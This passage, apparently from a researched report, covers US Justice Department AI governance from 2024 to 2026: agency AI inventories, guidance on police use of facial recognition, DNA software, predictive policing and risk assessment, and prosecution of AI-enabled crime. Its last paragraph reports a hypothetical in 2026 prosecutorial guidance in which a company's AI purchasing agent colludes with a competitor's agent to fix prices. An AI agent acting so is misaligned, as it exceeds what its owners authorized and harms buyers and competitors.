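Even so, much of the earlier system survived. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to publish inventories. The new memo replaced "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" with a single category, "high-impact", which also covers uses with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies still had to assess the risks of these uses and apply minimum safeguards, so the hypothetical facial recognition program would have faced much the same review under either president. According to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is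 accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*, agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to meet these requirements and were then supposed to discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply.

### What the inventories show

The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* grew from 15 entries in 2023 to 241 in 2024, while Mayer was in office. Much of the increase probably came from better counting. All 42 parts of the department answered the request for information, and Mayer's office reviewed the answers with ETB representatives. The Marshals Service, for example, first reported in 2024 that it used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service with a database of billions of images taken from the internet.

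The 2025 inventory has 315 entries, of which 188 are in active use, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. About 62% of the active uses were in law enforcement. The 31% increase is from the previous year's 241 entries and counts pilots and tools still in development, so it does not show how much active use grew.

FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the department classed 114 of the 315 entries as high-impact, including software that the Bureau of Prisons uses to predict misconduct by new inmates. The Civil Division, which defends the government in lawsuits, went from one entry to 17. The article put the inventory's total two years earlier at four, but the department's own figures imply 15.

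The totals are a poor measure of how much AI the department uses. In 2024 it sometimes combined several offices' use of the same commercial product into one entry, and it withheld some sensitive law enforcement information. For 2025, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies leave out individual uses of some off-the-shelf commercial products if they certified that such uses existed and still listed any high-impact ones. Changes in reporting can also look like growth. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* found that three FBI facial recognition entries had 2025 start dates, although the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years.

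The same article described a more serious problem at the FBI, where none of the high-impact uses, all of them already in service, had completed the required risk management steps when the department published the inventory in January 2026. The FBI's entries had increased from 19 to 50. The Marshals Service left every risk management field blank for Amazon's Rekognition, which it was considering using to find duplicate prisoner records. This was less worrying because the service had not yet started using the software.

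Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that this was the second year the department had reported nothing about how it managed these risks. In the first, 2024, Mayer was in charge, and the department said details of its risk mitigation would follow. His office had made the department's AI much more visible, but the public still could not see whether the safeguards worked.

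It is unclear whether the department stopped any high-impact use after the April 2026 deadline. That month its chief data officer still listed an interim AI policy, an AI strategy and compliance plan, and a set of governance criteria as unfinished. The FBI kept adding tools. In August its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said the bureau had 139 approved uses (FedScoop, 2026).

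## 2024 to 2026: police use of AI and crimes committed with AI

Most American police officers work for cities, counties and states, so the Justice Department's rules for its own AI do not cover them. But Executive Order 14110 also required the Attorney General to report to the president on AI throughout the criminal justice system and to recommend limits on its use. The department published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, on December 3, 2024, seven weeks before President Biden left office.

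The order required the department to consult the Department of Homeland Security and the White House science office. The department also drew on public comments and on six "Justice AI" meetings that Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco held with police, civil society groups, AI companies and academics.

The report has no named author, and there is no record of what Mayer contributed. His name appears in two footnotes, one about his appointment and one citing a 2022 law review article he wrote with Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky about algorithms that treat very similar people differently. Given his office's responsibilities, he probably had some part in the report, but that isn't enough to attribute any particular recommendation to him.

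The department defined AI broadly enough to include both face-matching software and a formula that adds up points for a defendant's past convictions. Most AI in criminal justice in 2024 was the simpler, statistical kind.

### Identification and surveillance

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, converts it into a set of numbers called a template, and scores how similar that template is to others. A one-to-one search compares the face with a single photograph, for example to confirm a prison employee's identity. A one-to-many search compares the face with a database and returns a list of candidates. The FBI's system includes more than 67 million arrest photos.

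The main benefit is that police get leads faster, and sometimes get leads they could not have found otherwise. The FBI also uses the technology to identify missing people and abused children.

The software has improved quickly. In a 2017 federal test, the best algorithm missed 22% of true matches at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. By 2024, algorithms commonly missed less than 1%, but at a false positive rate of 3 in 1,000, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

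Public reports had linked facial recognition to seven mistaken arrests, almost all of Black people. That is a small number for a technology that police use widely, but it is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it because there are no comprehensive national figures on police use.

The federal tests are also less informative for police than they might seem, because they mostly use well-lit photographs of people close to the camera and facing it, while an investigator may have only a dim frame from a security camera near the ceiling. Many systems in use falsely match members of racial minorities more often than white people. Some developers have made significant progress on this, at least in controlled tests.

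An error does more harm when later steps seem to confirm it. Suppose facial recognition software picks out an innocent man who resembles a robber, and the police put his photograph in a lineup. The witness may choose him because he looks like the robber, which is also why the software picked him out. At least one police agency prohibits lineups based only on a facial recognition lead.

The Department of Justice recommended that police treat a match as a lead, which cannot establish probable cause without other evidence. It also recommended that a trained examiner, ideally someone outside the case team, review all the top candidates, possibly without seeing the software's scores or ranking. The Department said agencies should test software on the kinds of images they will use, log every search, and forbid searches based solely on protected activity such as attending a protest.

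The department told each agency to specify how much suspicion police need before they search, but did not recommend a standard. Some agencies let investigators decide, while others require reasonable suspicion or probable cause. In his own article on police hacking, Mayer had recommended a specific standard, the same strict warrant that police need for a wiretap.

The department also warned that building databases from photographs taken from websites raises legal and ethical questions, and that the information attached to these photographs is less reliable than government records. But it did not tell police to avoid companies that do this, and its own Marshals Service was using one of them, Clearview AI.

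Police collect even more data with license plate readers, billions of records a year. These records help them find stolen cars and abducted children but also let them retrace a driver's movements. The cameras sometimes misread plates. The department recommended clear rules on where police may place cameras, how long they keep the records and when they may search them.

### Forensic analysis

Forensic laboratories use AI to compare fingerprints, interpret DNA and sort large collections of digital evidence. The department hoped AI would replace some subjective judgment in forensic work with methods other laboratories can reproduce.

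The best-developed example is probabilistic genotyping, which interprets samples containing DNA from several people. The software calculates how probable the observed DNA would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample, then divides this by how probable it would be if an unknown person had contributed instead. A result of 1,000 means that the observed DNA is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. The odds that the suspect left the DNA also depend on the other evidence in the case, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1.

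The main risk is that a laboratory relies on software nobody has properly checked. Two genotyping programs can give different results because they use different statistical methods and assumptions. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers concluded that studies had shown the method was valid only for some DNA mixtures, and that the companies selling the software had helped with most of those studies. Scholars also complained that trade secrets prevented independent checks.

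Laboratories around the world then tested the programs together, and vendors made it easier for opposing lawyers to examine their source code. A draft federal review in 2021 still found gaps in the evidence. But outside criticism had led to better testing, which makes this the report's most encouraging case.

The department's main recommendation was that laboratories should not base a conclusion on AI output alone. A qualified examiner should interpret the result. Laboratories should also test the software under their own working conditions, with data the developer did not use to build it, and avoid licenses that prevent outside experts from examining it.

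### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely to occur, or who is likely to commit it or become a victim, but it does not forecast specific crimes. Supporters argue that it helps police send a limited number of officers where they are most needed. Early research in Minneapolis found that crime fell in the "hot spots" that officers patrolled.

There is less evidence that sophisticated software helps. In a 2016 competition using crime data from Portland, Oregon, simple models were about as accurate as complex ones. The department thought that how police use a forecast may matter more than which program produced it.

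Critics worry most about feedback loops. If two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol one twice as heavily and so record twice as many offenses there, software trained on those records will rate that neighborhood as more dangerous. Police will then patrol it even more and record more offenses. Crime records are also incomplete because victims and witnesses reported only 41.5% of violent crimes and 31.8% of property crimes to police in 2022.

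Software that scores individuals can create the same loop. In one program, officers focused on the people with the most points and so were more likely to stop them, and each stop added more points. By the end of the 2010s, many police agencies had ended such programs because of concerns about effectiveness, bias and civil rights.

The Department of Justice did not recommend banning either type. It advised police to agree on goals with the community first and to compare the software with alternatives that do not use AI. It also suggested removing data that reflect police responses to earlier forecasts. This would weaken the feedback loop but be difficult, because police would have to know which arrests happened only because a forecast had sent officers to an area.

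The software's success is also difficult to measure. If extra patrols prevent the crimes that the software forecast, the forecast will look wrong, so the department recommended also testing the software on data from before police started using it.

### Risk assessment

Risk assessment tools estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges and prison officials use them in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. The department thought a good tool could be more accurate, consistent and open to review than human judgment alone, and could identify people whom courts can safely release.

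But even a high score is a weak prediction. When California evaluated several pretrial tools, only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offense. So a judge who jailed everyone with that score would detain three to five people who would not have been arrested for a violent offense, for each one who would.

Tools can also be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In this invented example, a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups:

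| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrested | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and later arrested | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people not arrested who were rated high risk | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in Group A who would not be arrested is four times as likely to receive one as such a person in the other group. Researchers have proved that, under realistic assumptions, no tool can treat groups equally on several such measures at once, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The arrest figures may also reflect biased policing, so the department suggested considering charges or convictions instead.

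The department recommended using these tools only after testing them on the local population, and only when the expected benefits clearly outweigh the risks. It said people should know when officials use a tool to assess them and, where feasible, be able to correct mistakes in the data. One of the report's firmest rules was that agencies should refuse any tool whose prediction model is a trade secret.

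The footnote citing Mayer's article concerns the cutoffs between risk categories. Tools usually turn a score into a label such as "moderate" or "high", so two people with almost identical scores can receive different labels. The department recommended letting agencies change the cutoffs and showing judges more than the label. Both recommendations fit the subject of Mayer's article, but other researchers had also criticized the use of categories.

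### Safeguards before and after deployment

The report's final chapter gives general advice for any criminal justice agency. An agency should first ask whether AI is better than the alternatives, decide who is responsible for it, list its existing uses and train its staff. Before it starts using a system, it should:

- write down permitted and prohibited uses, and never let AI output be the sole basis for a serious decision such as an arrest or a sentence;
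- tell the public in plain language what the system does and what data it uses;
- check where the training data came from and whether they suit the local area;
- test the system in realistic conditions, preferably using independent testers, and compare it with the current method;
- run a limited trial, reduce any risks it finds, and abandon the system if it cannot reduce them enough.

Afterward, it should:

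- monitor the system and arrange independent audits;
- repeat the earlier checks if the use, the data or the setting changes;
- keep consulting the people most affected, and give them a way to challenge the system's use.

Much of this matches the department's compliance plan for M-24-10. The department acknowledged that it was itself still working toward these goals and that small police agencies might be unable to meet all of them.

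### Critics and the report's later status

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, had asked for much stricter limits while the department was preparing the report. In comments for EPIC in May 2024, Fergusson (2024) called for bans on emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition. He argued against emotion recognition because facial expressions do not reliably show what people feel. He also argued that one-to-many searches invade the privacy of millions of people to find one suspect, and falsely identify people of color at rates up to 100 times higher than people of Eastern European descent.

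The department did not discuss emotion recognition in the report, and it chose to regulate one-to-many searches. The recent test results weaken Fergusson's claim that bias is inseparable from the technology, but not his privacy objection, because even a perfectly accurate system would search millions of innocent people's faces.

Fergusson also doubted that police would follow voluntary safeguards, because EPIC had found several cases of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and other agencies skipping legally required privacy assessments. The FBI's lack of progress on its mandatory risk management steps by January 2026 gives this concern some support.

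The report was never binding, and the department stated in it that it was not US government policy. By April 2025 the Trump administration had withdrawn the order that led to it and replaced M-24-10, which the department had cited throughout. Police agencies can still use the advice, but it is unclear how many do. The department had also recommended that federal agencies require proper testing when they fund police use of facial recognition. This could have given the advice force, but there is no sign that agencies introduced the requirement.

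### Criminal misuse of AI

While Mayer was in office, the department also worked on crimes committed with AI. Monaco led most of this work. In a speech at Oxford University in February 2024, she said that "AI may be the sharpest blade yet" among double-edged technologies. The department's *Shaping the Department’s Artificial Intelligence Efforts 2021-2025*, a summary of her office's work, lists her main policies.

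Monaco instructed federal prosecutors to seek longer prison sentences when AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. A fraudster who cloned the voices of hundreds of victims' relatives might qualify, but one who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email probably would not. This distinction is important to the policy because criminals now use AI for ordinary tasks too. Her office also sought a specific increase for AI misuse in the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges consult when choosing a sentence.

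Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Justice AI meetings covered the department's own use of AI and the misuse of AI by others. At one meeting, she and members of the European Parliament discussed hostile governments using AI to undermine elections. At the sixth, privacy and consumer groups discussed algorithmic discrimination and the collection of biometric data, according to the Department of Justice's *Update on Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco’s Justice AI Convenings*.

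Monaco and the Criminal Division also met corporate compliance executives to prepare new guidance for prosecutors. Prosecutors investigating a company consider how well it tries to prevent and detect crime. From September 2024, the Criminal Division expected companies' compliance programs to cover both the risks that AI creates and the use of AI to find problems.

In April 2024 John T. Lynch Jr., chief of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the US Copyright Office in support of a safe harbor for researchers who independently test AI for bias. These researchers can face claims under copyright law if they bypass a program's technical protections. Lynch noted that the department benefits from their work, including in civil rights cases.

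Mayer has no documented role in any of these four initiatives. His job included advising the department's leaders on AI, so he may have been consulted. The researcher letter, which Lynch signed, is the closest to Mayer's own interests, since he had exposed Google's tracking of Safari users by testing its servers from outside.

### The 2026 task force and corporate guidance

In November 2026, long after Mayer's term, the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Bonk (2026) reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* that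 one stated purpose is to stop AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad."

Monaco had the same aim, and she had also made AI the top priority of an existing strike force on sensitive technology. But the new task force has a job her program lacked, because it is taking over the unit that sues states over their AI laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*.

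On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance builds on the 2024 approach and creates no new legal obligations. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, how they track its risks and how managers respond to incidents.

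The new guidance also covers AI that acts in ways its owner did not plan. If a company's AI purchasing agent began fixing prices with a competitor's agent, that alone would not make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors would ask whether managers had willfully taken part or deliberately ignored the signs. Instructing the software to follow the law would not be enough to show effective controls, but Smalley reported that catching the problem early and reporting it could count strongly in the company's favor.
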